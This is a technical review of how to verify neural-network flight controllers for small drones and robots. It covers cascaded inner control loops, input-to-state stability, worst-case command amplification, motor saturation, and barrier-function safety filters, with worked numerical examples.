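# Verifying Learned Controllers for Small Autonomous Vehicles, and What an Analysable Inner Control Layer Can Guarantee

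## Small vehicles, nested control loops and what a proof about them says

Small drones and ground robots increasingly take their commands from neural networks. Such a network, called a learned policy, maps the vehicle's measured state to a command. Designers train it either on recorded data or by trial and error in a simulator. Engineers can usually work out on paper what a hand-written control law will do, but a trained network is much harder to predict. Its behaviour depends on weights that may number in the hundreds of thousands, and reading them is almost no help in predicting what the network will do in a state that nobody has tried.

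Researchers bound that behaviour in two ways. They can analyse the network and the vehicle together and prove properties of the combined system. Or they can leave the network unanalysed and put a simple, fast controller, called the inner layer, between it and the motors, hoping that a proof about this layer will hold whatever the network commands. Both approaches start from a model of the vehicle.

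### The quadrotor, the car and their loops

A quadrotor is an aircraft with four propellers that all push along the airframe's own upward axis. *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025), which concerns a small research drone called the Crazyflie, describes a quadrotor's motion with twelve numbers: three coordinates of position, three angles (roll, pitch and yaw), three linear velocities and three angular velocities, which engineers call body rates. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) uses a more detailed model with seventeen numbers. It adds the four rotor speeds, because a motor needs time to reach a new speed, and uses four numbers instead of three for orientation.

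A quadrotor's propellers push along only one axis, so it has to tilt to move sideways. It tilts by producing more thrust on one side than on the other, which makes it rotate. At constant height, a tilt of 20 degrees gives a sideways acceleration of about 3.6 m/s². Autopilots work backwards from the desired movement to the motor thrusts, using four nested controllers. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describe an open-source autopilot in which the position loop turns a position error into a desired velocity. The velocity loop turns a velocity error into a desired acceleration, which the software converts to a tilt and a total thrust. The attitude loop turns the tilt error into a desired body rate, and the body-rate loop turns the body-rate error into motor commands. An inner layer can be analysed because most of these loops are simple. They are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers,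 whose output is a weighted sum of the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, or something simpler still.

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the loops of ArduCopter, another open-source autopilot, from its code. Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie* gives the manufacturer's figures for that drone.

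| Loop | What it passes down | ArduCopter (Konapalli and colleagues) | Crazyflie (Bitcraze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | velocity | 50 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Velocity | acceleration, hence tilt and thrust | 100 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Attitude | body rates | 400 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Body rate | motor commands | 400 Hz | 500 Hz |

The rates depend on the hardware. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* gives 400 Hz on a Pixhawk flight controller but 100 Hz on APM2.x boards.

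A loop's update rate is how often it recomputes its output, and the vehicle responds far more slowly. For a rotorcraft built for long unattended missions, *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems for Remote-Sensing Data* (2019) reports bandwidths of about 40 rad/s for body rate, 5 to 10 rad/s for attitude and 1 to 2 rad/s for translation. The reciprocals give rough response times of 25 milliseconds, 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and 0.5 to 1 second. Designers want this separation because, according to *Design of a Trajectory Tracking Controller for a Nanoquadcopter* (2016), an inner loop should ideally settle before the outer loop changes its command, and the two lose synchronisation if the inner loop responds too slowly. But each loop is only a few times faster than the one outside it, so at any moment the vehicle has not quite done what the outer loop commanded.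 The difference is the tracking error, and most of the guarantees in this field depend on it.

A small car is easier. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, use the unicycle model, with two coordinates x₁ and x₂, a heading θ, and two inputs, forward speed u₁ and turning rate u₂:

x₁′ = u₁ cos θ,  x₂′ = u₁ sin θ,  θ′ = u₂

The prime marks a rate of change. A common test problem in verification, which *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses, treats speed as a state as well, so it has four states. Neither model describes a vehicle that would fall out of the air if its controller responded late.

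### Where a learned policy can sit

A designer can have a network supply the command at any level of the chain, in place of the loops above it. The Crazyflie's firmware already handles ordinary commands this way. According to Bitcraze, a body-rate command activates only the body-rate loop, an attitude command also activates the attitude loop, and so on up the chain.

At the lowest level, the network sets the motors directly and no inner layer remains. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) replaces the whole cascade with a network that outputs motor speeds. PX4 treats such controllers as experimental. PX4's *Neural Networks* describes a module trained for one airframe and recommends retraining for any other, while PX4's *Neural Network Control* also lists RAPTOR, a pre-trained network meant to adapt to different quadrotors. One level up, the network commands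 total thrust and body rates. Above that, it can command tilt angles. *Model Predictive Path-Following Control for a Quadrotor* (2025) uses this interface with an optimising controller instead of a network, on top of the Crazyflie's 500 Hz attitude controller. At still higher levels, the network commands velocities or, above those, waypoints, and chooses only where to go. Simulators can support more than one level; *Learning to Fly* (2021), for instance, accepts either motor speeds or desired velocities.

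The choice of command matters a good deal in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies that differed only in what they commanded: single-rotor thrusts, thrust with body rates, or velocities. When the test simulator matched the training simulator, the average position error on the fastest racing trajectory was 9 cm for rotor thrusts, 12 cm for body rates and nearly 2 m for velocities. They then tested policies trained on randomised physics in a simulator with a more accurate aerodynamic model and a 20 ms delay. At least one of the ten rotor-thrust policies crashed on each of the four most demanding of the eight trajectories. The body-rate policies flew all eight, with an error of 15 cm on the fastest. The velocity policies also stayed in the air, but flew far off course. On the real drone, with a communication latency of 60 ms, the rotor-thrust policies were too sensitive to delay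 to fly at all.

Even a thin inner layer compensates for a lot of modelling error, while a thick one reduces agility. But these results are averages over chosen trajectories, so they don't bound the worst case.

### The closed loop between samples

The vehicle and its controller together form a closed loop: the state determines the command, and the command changes the state. The vehicle moves continuously, while a digital controller measures the state at intervals of T seconds, computes an output and holds it until the next measurement. With x for the state, u for the controller's output, w for disturbances such as wind, and π for the policy, the loop is

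x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),  where u(t) = π(x(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T

and k counts the samples. Control engineers call this sample-and-hold. A typical simulation, in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026), updates every controller at 50 Hz, so T is 20 ms, and integrates the motion in 5 ms steps in between. A drone flying at 2 m/s covers 4 cm during one such interval with its command frozen.

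An inner control layer updates faster than the policy that commands it. If the policy sends a tilt command 50 times a second to a 500 Hz attitude loop, the loop updates ten times while each command stays fixed. Matni and colleagues analyse this arrangement with a slow planner above a feedback layer that runs at 1 kHz or more. The planner uses a reduced-order model, which omits the fast vehicle dynamics that the lower layer handles. They point out that a plan that satisfies its safety constraints at every planning step is not guaranteed to satisfy them between steps, so a proof has to cover those intervals separately.

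### Four claims about a wall

A safety property is a condition on the state that must hold throughout a flight. An example is "never closer than 0.5 m to the wall". Let d be the distance in metres from the wall to the nearest part of the vehicle, and let h = d − 0.5. The safe set is all states with h ≥ 0. A vehicle can be in the safe set and still be about to leave it, as when a drone is 0.6 m from the wall and approaching at 3 m/s. Engineers use "safety" for four different kinds of claim about such a property.

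Suppose the drone starts between 2 and 3 m from the wall, at no more than 1 m/s, in gusts of no more than 3 m/s. A sound bound over five seconds would guarantee that d is at least 0.5 m for every allowed start and pattern of gusts, at every instant from 0 to 5 seconds, including those between samples. It would not cover any later time. A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when its model is unsafe. Tools for finding such bounds compute a set certain to contain every state the vehicle can reach. This set is usually too large, so a failed proof does not show that the vehicle is dangerous.

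An invariant set, which is a set of states that the vehicle never leaves once inside, gives a guarantee with no time limit. If the drone can always brake at 4 m/s², stopping from an approach speed v takes v²/8 metres. A candidate set therefore contains all states in which d − 0.5 ≥ v²/8 whenever the drone is approaching the wall. At an approach speed of 2 m/s, for example, the drone must be at least 1 m away. Provided that the controller brakes fully whenever the state reaches the edge of this set, the state stays inside and d never falls below 0.5 m. The claim would be that the whole set is safe and that every flight that starts in it stays there for all time, under every allowed disturbance. The claim does not cover flights that start outside the set. A real calculation would also have to allow for delay, since a quadrotor must tilt before it can brake.

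A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure rather than covering every flight. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) samples starting states uniformly from a stated region, adds random sensor and actuator noise, and simulates flights of a fixed length. For the wall, its guarantee would be that, with at least 99% confidence, a flight drawn from this distribution has at most a 1% probability of coming closer than 0.5 m within the fixed length. The paper also counts a flight as a failure if its performance falls below a stated level. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sampled flights are unrepresentative. In the simplest scheme, 459 independent runs of one fixed policy without a failure are enough, because a policy that failed more than 1% of the time would pass them all with a probability below 0.99⁴⁵⁹,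 which is just under 1%. The guarantee still allows a collision in one of every two hundred flights, and it doesn't cover days windier than those sampled.

A test result would show only that in, say, forty flights in a particular hall, the smallest measured distance was 0.62 m. This is logically the weakest of the four claims, since it implies nothing about the forty-first flight. But if the flights were real rather than simulated, it is the only one that does not depend on a model.

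### What is different about small vehicles

The quadrotor that Cao and colleagues flew has a single-core 180 MHz chip with 256 kB of working memory, whereas racing drones with learned policies have used embedded graphics processors that draw up to 15 W. A network for the smaller chip has to be compact. Their networks had two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each and took between 10 and 259 microseconds per decision on a separate 128 MHz test board. Smaller networks are generally easier to verify, but the chip's limits also restrict any safety check that has to run in flight.

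The dynamics are fast and, without feedback, unstable. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, policies that commanded body rates could hover with no noticeable loss of performance under an unexpected 60 ms delay, but crashed on a racing trajectory under the same delay.

Light airframes also move easily in wind, and their parameters are uncertain. The vehicle in that study had a mass of 0.768 kg and a nominal drag coefficient of 0.3 newtons per metre per second. At those values, a sudden 3 m/s gust pushes with 0.9 N, about an eighth of the vehicle's weight. Without correction, it would carry the vehicle roughly 15 cm sideways in half a second, or about 30% of a half-metre margin. During training, Kaufmann and colleagues prepared their policies for the real drone by varying mass and inertia by 30% either way and drag from zero to twice its nominal value. Tracking errors still rose in real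 flight, which they attribute mainly to battery voltage, imperfect maps from motor command to thrust, and uneven mass distribution. A proof has to allow for such effects or assume they are absent.

### The argument for a proven inner layer

If the velocity, attitude and body-rate loops form the inner layer and the network commands only velocities, the case for safety depends on four premises.

1. The inner layer follows its commands. For every command in some set V, and every allowed disturbance, the tracking error stays below a known bound.
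2. The commands lie in a known set. Whatever the network outputs, the command that reaches the inner layer belongs to V.
3. Every command in V is safe. A vehicle that follows it to within the error bound stays at least 0.5 m from the wall.
4. The model matches the vehicle. The dynamics, delays and disturbances assumed in premises 1 and 3 include those of the real machine.

If all four premises hold, the vehicle never comes closer than 0.5 m, whatever the network's weights. The network can be any size, and retraining it does not invalidate the proof. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a few PID loops, and the following sections test the premises and examine the rival approach of proving properties of the network itself.

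Premise 2 looks the easiest to satisfy, since software can clip a command, and PX4 already limits the commanded velocity, thrust and body rate. But clipping to a fixed range does little for premise 3. A limit of 1 m/s admits the command "1 m/s towards the wall", and a vehicle that follows it perfectly will hit the wall. V therefore has to shrink as the vehicle nears the wall, so some component needs the wall's position. Konapalli and colleagues raise a related security concern: autopilot controllers are typically designed on the assumption that their commands are trustworthy, so legitimate-looking commands can produce unsafe flight even when the control loops work as designed.

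In practice, Premise 1 is often only assumed. In a worked example of a ground robot, Matni and colleagues assume a tracking error of at most 0.05 in each coordinate and shrink the planner's permitted region to allow for it. This is the right way to use such a bound, but they also say that common tracking controllers typically come without one.

Cao and colleagues' results are a warning about premise 4. One of their designs added a small network to a fixed linear controller derived from an approximate model of the quadrotor. In simulation, it passed statistical verification at all five network sizes and both control rates, a better record than the network alone. On the real quadrotor, it crashed at both 50 Hz and 100 Hz, while the network alone completed the course. They attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which degraded badly when the real vehicle differed from the approximate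 model.

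## What an inner control layer guarantees for any command

Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a network except the range of commands that the software lets through. The network may hold one command for the whole flight, jump between extremes fifty times a second, or react to the vehicle's state in the most damaging way available. A guarantee that covers all of these cases has to come from the inner layer and the physics. Such a guarantee is feasible because the inner layer is simple. Matni and colleagues explain that it has to be, because only simple feedback laws can run fast enough to stabilise the vehicle.

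### Input-to-state stability

The property that engineers look for is input-to-state stability. A system has it if bounded inputs keep the state bounded, smaller inputs give a smaller bound, and the effect of the starting state dies out. For a state x and an input u whose size never exceeds U, the definition is

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(U)  for all t ≥ 0

The function β grows with the size of the starting state and falls to zero as time passes. The function γ, called the gain, is zero for zero input and grows with U. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, the state stays within a distance γ(U) of its resting point. The bound holds for every input signal of size at most U, even one from an adversary who watches the state and picks the worst input at each moment, so it can be used with a network that nobody has analysed.

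A claim of this kind always refers to a particular input, which is often not the command. *Quadrotor Stabilization with Safety Guarantees* (2024) treats aerodynamic drag as the disturbance. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) proves that the body rates of its damaged quadrotor are input-to-state stable with torque as the input. Bounded torque therefore produces bounded rates, but such a bound can still allow a vehicle to spin far too fast to fly usefully.

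The property can also be local. *Semi-global Exponential Stability for Dual Quaternion Based Rigid-Body Tracking Control* (2023) defines a version that holds only if the starting state is smaller than one constant and the input never exceeds another. If an inner layer's proof is local, its command range must fit within the input limit.

### A velocity loop under arbitrary commands

The simplest useful case is a loop that controls speed along one direction:

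v′ = −k(v − c) + w

Here v is the speed, c the commanded speed, k the feedback gain and w the acceleration that wind causes. V now stands for the largest command the software permits, so |c| ≤ V, and we assume that |w| ≤ W.

Suppose the speed reaches V + W/k. The feedback term is then at most −k(V + W/k − V), which is −W. The wind adds at most W, so the speed cannot rise any further. The same argument works in the opposite direction, so the speeds between −(V + W/k) and V + W/k form an invariant set. With V = 2 m/s, W = 1 m/s² and k = 5 per second, the limit is 2.2 m/s. Solving the equation gives the full input-to-state bound:

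|v(t)| ≤ e^(−kt) |v(0)| + (1 − e^(−kt)) (V + W/k)

A drone that starts at 3 m/s is within 0.07 m/s of the limit after half a second, whatever the network commands.

A higher gain reduces only the wind's share of the limit. At k = 10 per second the limit is 2.1 m/s, and no gain brings it below the 2 m/s that the network is allowed to command. Sensor error adds directly to the limit, whatever the gain, because the loop regulates the measured speed. If the measurement can be wrong by 0.3 m/s, the limit rises from 2.2 to 2.5 m/s. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) derives bounds on the largest error of this kind, which a designer can add to the safety margin.

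A bound on speed is much weaker than a bound on tracking error. If the drone is flying at −2.2 m/s when the command jumps to +2 m/s, the tracking error is 4.2 m/s. The first premise of the argument for a proven inner layer is that the tracking error is small for every command. The loop satisfies this premise if the command can change only slowly, but not if it can jump. If the command changes by at most R per second, the tracking error settles below (W + R)/k, which is 0.6 m/s for R = 2 m/s². For a policy that updates 50 times a second in steps of at most 0.04 m/s, the bound is nearly the same, 0.62 m/s. The inner layer can enforce such a rate limit itself, without any information about the network.

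*Proofs of Control of a Quadrotor and a Ground Vehicle* (2018) proves the corresponding result for a quadrotor's attitude loop. The input in its proof is the rate of change of the commanded angle, and the designer can make the resulting attitude error as small as desired by raising the feedback gains. *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten quadrotor runs, where the gap between the measured motion and a simple model's prediction peaked when the velocity command changed. The gap reached 35% of the assumed bound for position and 34% for velocity. However, a certified policy supplied those commands, so the spare margin is little evidence of how large the gap would be under a hostile sequence of commands.

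### Why step tests understate the worst case

The velocity loop above assumes that the drone can accelerate the instant the loop asks. In fact it has to tilt first. If acceleration follows demand with a response time τ, the loop becomes second-order:

v″ + 2zω v′ + ω² v = ω² c,  where ω² = k/τ and z = 1/(2√(kτ))

Here z is the damping ratio, and a loop with z below 1 overshoots. A τ of 0.2 seconds is at the slow end of the attitude response times in the previous section. With that τ and k = 5 per second, z is 0.5, so the loop overshoots.

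Engineers usually test such a loop with a step: they change the command from 0 to 1 and record the peak. Each swing of the response past its target is smaller than the one before by the factor

r = exp(−πz / √(1 − z²))

so the step response peaks at 1 + r. A command that keeps switching between +1 and −1 can do much worse. Suppose it switches whenever the response turns around, and that the last turning point was at −a. The new command is 1 + a away, so the response overshoots it by r(1 + a) and turns at 1 + r(1 + a). The swings grow until a = 1 + r(1 + a), which gives

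a = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

No other command between −1 and +1 produces a larger output. For a linear loop, the largest possible output equals the total distance the step response travels up and down before it settles. That distance is (1 + r) + (r + r²) + (r² + r³) + …, which sums to the same formula.

| Damping ratio z | Peak after a step | Peak under the worst steady sine wave | Peak under the worst switching command |
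|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 2.55 | 3.22 |

At z = 0.2, a step test would show a 53% overshoot, but the true worst case is more than three times the command. The response builds up quickly from rest, with successive peaks at 1.53, 2.33, 2.75 and 2.98 times the command. A frequency sweep, which engineers also use, gives a closer estimate but still underestimates the worst case.

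The sine-wave column gives the loop's root-mean-square (RMS) gain, which compares average signal sizes, and the last column gives its peak gain. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, draw this distinction for discrete-time systems. A collision depends on the largest excursion, so peak gain is the relevant measure here. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* recommends it for signals that are persistent but bounded, such as attacks. Commands from an unanalysed policy are best treated the same way, even though they are not malicious.

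With tilt lag included, and z = 0.5 in the velocity loop, commands of up to 2 m/s can produce speeds of up to 2.78 m/s. The lag also raises the wind's largest contribution from 0.2 to 0.34 m/s. The total speed in this linear model can therefore reach about 3.1 m/s, compared with 2.2 m/s with instant tilting.

Loops with more states have no such simple formula, but a computer can still bound their peak gain. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives a standard test for a linear loop with input u and output y. The computer searches for a matrix P and three positive numbers λ, ε and μ that satisfy two matrix inequalities. The first inequality implies that the energy-like function xᵀPx falls whenever it exceeds ε/λ times the square of the largest input. A loop that starts from rest therefore stays inside the ellipsoid where xᵀPx is at most that value.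 The second inequality implies that, inside this ellipsoid, the output is at most μ times the largest input. Any μ that satisfies both inequalities is therefore an upper bound on the peak gain, although it may be larger than the true value.

### What stays unbounded

A layer that limits tilt can still let bad commands move the drone several metres. If the layer accepts tilt commands of up to 20 degrees and follows them perfectly, a hovering drone can accelerate sideways at 3.6 m/s². Two seconds of bad commands can then move it about 7 m and leave it travelling at about 7 m/s. Stopping it with the opposite tilt takes another two seconds and another 7 m. With the mass and drag coefficient of Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, drag reduces the distance in the first two seconds to 5.6 m. A real attitude loop also overshoots. If its damping ratio is 0.5, a 20-degree limit on the command permits a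 tilt of nearly 28 degrees in the worst case.

An inner control layer bounds the quantity it regulates, but anything that accumulates from that quantity can keep growing. It grows faster the lower the policy sits in the chain of control loops.

| What the policy commands | What the inner layer can bound | What the worst commands can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Body rate, up to 2 rad/s | Body rates | Tilt the drone from level to 90 degrees in 0.8 s |
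| Tilt, up to 20 degrees | Body rates, tilt | Carry it 7 m in 2 s |
| Velocity, up to 2 m/s | Body rates, tilt, speed | Carry it 4.4 m in 2 s, using the simple 2.2 m/s limit |

If the policy also commands total thrust with no lower limit, it can cut the motors for one second and drop the drone 4.9 m.

An inner layer can guarantee limits on tilt, body rates and speed whatever the network commands, if it controls those quantities. A drone that stays within 20 or 30 degrees of level does not flip over, and a lower speed limit makes an impact less severe. These limits also keep the vehicle in the region where the simple models used in other proofs are accurate.

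The layer cannot guarantee position in the same way, so preventing a collision still requires a component that uses the obstacles' locations to change the command. The layer also cannot guarantee that the vehicle reaches its goal, because a network that always commands zero velocity satisfies every bound in the table.

### A learned correction on top of a fixed law

Some designs, such as the residual policies of Cao and colleagues, keep a fixed control law running and let the network add to its output. A designer can treat the learned term as one more disturbance and reuse the fixed law's proof only if the software caps that term.

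Suppose a network adds an acceleration a to the simple velocity loop, so that v′ = −5(v − c) + w + a. Without a cap, it could output a = 6v, which would cancel the feedback that the proof relies on. The loop would become v′ = v + 5c + w, and the speed would grow exponentially. If the software clips a to at most 1 m/s² in either direction, the learned term can do no more harm than extra wind of the same strength. The limit on speed becomes 2 + (1 + 1)/5, or 2.4 m/s, even if the network outputs the worst allowed value of a in every state.

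Capping the learned correction at 1 m/s² also limits its benefit, since it can then cancel at most 1 m/s² of wind. The correction may well improve an average flight, but it worsens the guaranteed limit from 2.2 to 2.4 m/s, because the proof has to allow for a correction that pushes the same way as the wind.

Cao and colleagues' formula puts no separate limit on the learned term, and the fixed term alone guarantees nothing about the sum of the two. Their statistical check covers that sum, so a retrained network would need a new check.

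Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, take a different route and bound the error of the learned term instead of its size. Their network-like component is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies an error estimate with each prediction. It predicts the unknown forces on the drone, and the controller subtracts the prediction. For height, with x₁ the height error and x₂ the vertical speed, the loop becomes

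x₂′ = −h₂x₂ − h₁x₁ + (f − f̂)

where f is the true disturbance, f̂ the prediction and h₁ and h₂ the feedback gains. A constant leftover error of 0.5 m/s² with h₁ = 10 per second squared causes a steady height error of 5 cm. If better predictions halve the leftover, the designer can halve h₁ and keep the same accuracy. In their full design, the tracking error falls exponentially to a prescribed level, and the gains needed for this depend on the bound on the leftover error.

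Bounding the learned model's error makes better use of the model than capping its output, because an accurate prediction can then be as large as the disturbance it cancels. But the error bounds hold only with high probability, and only as far as the statistical model's assumptions are right, whereas a cap needs no assumptions about the network. A cautious designer could use both, basing the hard limit on the cap and using the error estimate for tuning.

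### When the motors reach their limits

Real motors have a maximum thrust, so they cannot always deliver the force the feedback computes, as we have assumed so far. A loop that hits this limit no longer behaves linearly, and high gains make hitting it more likely. Colombo and colleagues list motor saturation among the drawbacks of high-gain feedback, and they assume in their analysis that commands stay within the actuator limits.

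With a 20-degree tilt limit, any tracking error above 0.7 m/s saturates the velocity loop. A jump in command from −2 to +2 m/s would require 20 m/s² of acceleration, and so a tilt of about 64 degrees. The simple 2.2 m/s speed limit still holds, because at that speed the loop needs only enough force to counter 1 m/s² of acceleration from wind.

The linear formula fails once the wind pushes the drone harder than the drone can push back. With Kaufmann and colleagues' figures, a 12 m/s wind accelerates a stationary drone at 4.7 m/s². If the command is zero, the formula predicts a drift of at most 4.7/5, or 0.9 m/s. But a drone that can tilt only 20 degrees can't fully counter that wind, and it drifts at about 2.9 m/s.

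Saturation also causes a subtler problem, which depends on how many integrators (steps in which one quantity accumulates into the next) separate the motors from the controlled quantity. In the linear quadrotor model in *Benchmark* (Carrilho da Cunha, 2015), torque changes body rate, body rate changes tilt, tilt changes velocity and velocity changes position. Tilt is therefore two integrators away from torque, velocity three and position four.

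*L_p-stabilization of integrator chains subject to input saturation using Lyapunov-based homogeneous design* (Chitour, Harmouche and Laghrouche, 2014) reviews known results on integrator chains whose input saturates. With two integrators, a suitable linear feedback brings the system to rest from any starting state, and the response stays bounded when a disturbance is added to the computed input before the limit applies. With three or more, no linear feedback can bring the system to rest from every starting state. Linear feedback can therefore give a global guarantee for a saturating attitude loop, at least in this simplified model, but not for a single linear law that computes torque directly from position or velocity.

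The classic remedy is nested saturation, which puts a separate limit on each stage of the feedback. *Global stabilization of multiple integrators by a bounded feedback* (2015) extends this line of work to actuators with a limit on how fast their output can change. It bounds the feedback and its successive derivatives, and tests the design in simulations of a three-integrator chain. The extension matters for drones because propellers take time to change speed. Autopilots that limit velocity, tilt and body rate in turn have a similar structure, but this similarity does not prove anything about a particular autopilot.

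Chitour and colleagues also find a weakness in nested saturation. A bounded disturbance inside the outermost limit can cancel the inner stages of the feedback if it is as large as they are. This leaves a saturated linear law, which cannot stabilise a chain of three or more integrators. The cap on a learned correction therefore has to be small compared with the feedback it is added to. Chitour and colleagues construct other feedback laws that keep a finite gain for chains of any length, but these differ from the PID loops in most autopilots.

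### Formal analyses of drone controllers

Carrilho da Cunha applied an automatic verification tool to an attitude controller for the Crazyflie. The controller has an inner loop for body rates and vertical speed, and an outer loop for orientation and height. He chose an update rate of 100 Hz, although the firmware allowed 500 Hz, and made each loop five to eight times slower than the layer below it.

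His proof covers the body-rate loop. A tool called SpaceEx computed a set containing all the states the loop could reach within a fixed time from any starting rates between −1 and +1 rad/s on each axis, then repeated the calculation from that set. It stopped when a new set lay entirely inside an earlier one, because the loop could then reach nothing outside the sets already found. This proves that the rates in the model stay bounded for all time. To handle the terms in which two body rates multiply each other, he enclosed each product between flat planes. The enclosure is valid only while the rates stay within 1 rad/s.

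The result is weak evidence of how the controller handles arbitrary commands. The model treats the controller as continuous, and the simulations, which set the commanded rates to zero, showed a 20% overshoot from a non-zero starting rate. The linear design has a damping ratio of 0.71, so its worst-case amplification of commands is 1.09 by the formula above. That figure ignores motor limits, sampling and the coupling between axes. Flight tests were still only planned at publication.

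Most other analyses are pen-and-paper proofs that use a Lyapunov function. *Robust Adaptive Geometric Tracking Controls on SO(3)* (2011) proves that a quadrotor's attitude errors stay bounded if the disturbance has a known bound. *Geometric Adaptive Control for a Quadrotor UAV with Wind Disturbance Rejection* (2018) also covers position, and proves that under wind the errors converge exponentially to a set around zero that the designer can make arbitrarily small by adjusting the gains. *A Perception-feedback position-tracking control for quadrotors* (2025) shows that errors eventually stay bounded even if the disturbance's size is unknown. But the bound then has no numerical value, so a designer cannot use it to set a half-metre margin.

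Proofs like these usually concern a smooth reference trajectory, which Colombo and colleagues explicitly require. A network whose commands change in steps does not provide one, so the inner layer must first filter the commands to smooth them. The proof then applies to the filtered command, and the filter's lag becomes part of the tracking error.

*Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Experimental Validation* (2026) is closer to what an inner layer needs, since it proves hard limits on the state of a quadcopter attitude controller and tests the controller experimentally. Its Lyapunov function grows without bound as the state approaches a limit, and the proof shows that the function stays finite, so the state can never reach the limit. This method can enforce limits on tilt and body rates directly, whereas a gain calculation would only bound how far a command can push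 them.

In *Proofs of Control of a Quadrotor and a Ground Vehicle*, the outer loop is also input-to-state stable, but only while the attitude error stays below a fixed limit. The proof bounds both how much a changing tilt command disturbs the attitude and how much an attitude error changes the next tilt command. High inner-loop gains can make the first effect small enough that a disturbance shrinks each time it travels around the two loops. The second bound comes from the outer loop's known formula. A network that replaces this loop has no such formula, so the designer must either analyse the network or limit how quickly its commands can change.

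## When commands planned on a simple model stay safe on the full vehicle

Keeping a drone away from a wall requires a component that restricts the network's commands according to where the wall is. Designers usually build this component on a reduced-order model in which the vehicle moves at exactly the commanded velocity. To argue that the real vehicle is safe, they first prove that the commands are safe for the simple model, then bound how far the real vehicle departs from those commands.

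### The tracking-rate theorem

Matni and colleagues state the central result for a vehicle with configuration q, which is its position and, where they matter, its angles. A function h(q) is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The learned policy supplies a desired velocity, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that would make

h′ ≥ −a h

if the vehicle followed it exactly. The constant a, measured per second, is the barrier rate. The inequality lets the vehicle approach the edge of the safe set quickly from far away, but the permitted rate of approach shrinks to zero at the edge. So h can decay towards zero and never pass it. If some velocity always satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function for the simple model.

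The real vehicle moves at q′ instead of the safe velocity v_s(q), with tracking error e = q′ − v_s(q). The theorem assumes that this error dies away exponentially,

|e(t)| ≤ M exp(−kt) |e(0)|

where k is the tracking rate and M allows the error to grow at first. It also assumes that the slope of h never exceeds some constant K, and that k is greater than a. The vehicle then stays safe for all time if, at the start,

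h(q) ≥ K M |e| / (k − a)

The proof is short. A tracking error can lower h at a rate of at most K|e|, so h′ is at least −a h − K M exp(−kt) |e(0)|. Integrating this gives

h(t) ≥ exp(−at) [ h(0) − K M |e(0)| (1 − exp(−(k − a)t)) / (k − a) ]

If k > a, the term subtracted inside the bracket never exceeds K M |e(0)| / (k − a), which is the distance the starting condition requires.

The designer needs only the numbers k and M, not a model of the motors, the airframe or the inner layer's code. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) proves an earlier version of this result and reports tests on a Segway, a drone and a quadruped. Matni and colleagues describe experiments in which a drone and a quadruped avoided obstacles using the same filter, which modelled each as a point moving at the commanded velocity. When the quadruped's filter used the unicycle model instead, the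 robot stayed safe with less unnecessary caution.

The theorem does not account for wind or model error, and Matni and colleagues assume that every layer updates and communicates with the others fast enough for the continuous equations to hold. A plan that was safe on the simple model was evidently not enough in a test they describe, where a four-legged robot had to place its feet on stepping stones. The robot missed six times with a barrier condition in the planner alone, five times with one in the fast controller alone, and never in 140 steps with both.

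The theorem also restricts the learned policy. The safe velocity must depend only on the configuration, so the policy can't use memory or the vehicle's current speed. If the command jumps, so does the tracking error, and the starting condition must hold again at that moment. With K = M = 1, k = 5 and a = 1, a jump of 4 m/s requires 1 m of free space. If the policy makes such jumps fifty times a second, the error doesn't have time to die away between them.

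### A drone approaching a wall

Let d be the distance to a line in front of the wall that the drone must not cross, and v its speed towards the line. Then h = d, K = 1, and the safe speed is a·d. With a = 1 per second, the drone may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. The tracking error is e = v − a·d, and with M = 1 the starting condition becomes

d ≥ |e| / (k − a)

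Suppose the drone is 2 m from the line and approaching at 5 m/s, which is 3 m/s too fast. With k = 5 it needs 0.75 m, so it passes the check. With k = 2 it needs 3 m, so it fails, and it does cross the line after 1.1 seconds and travel 8 cm beyond it. If k were no greater than a, any excess speed would eventually carry the drone across the line from any distance.

Now consider what k = 5 demands of the motors. For the error to fall at this rate, the drone has to brake at

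a·v + k·e = 5 + 15 = 20 m/s²

The 20-degree tilt limit from the previous section allows at most 3.6 m/s² of acceleration. A drone that tilted to that limit instantly and held it would still cross the line at 3.3 m/s, so no controller could stop it in time. The theorem is correct, but its assumption of exponential tracking is false in this state. Choosing a lower tracking rate doesn't help, because even the lowest rate that passes the test, k = 2.5, requires 12.5 m/s², or a tilt of 52 degrees.

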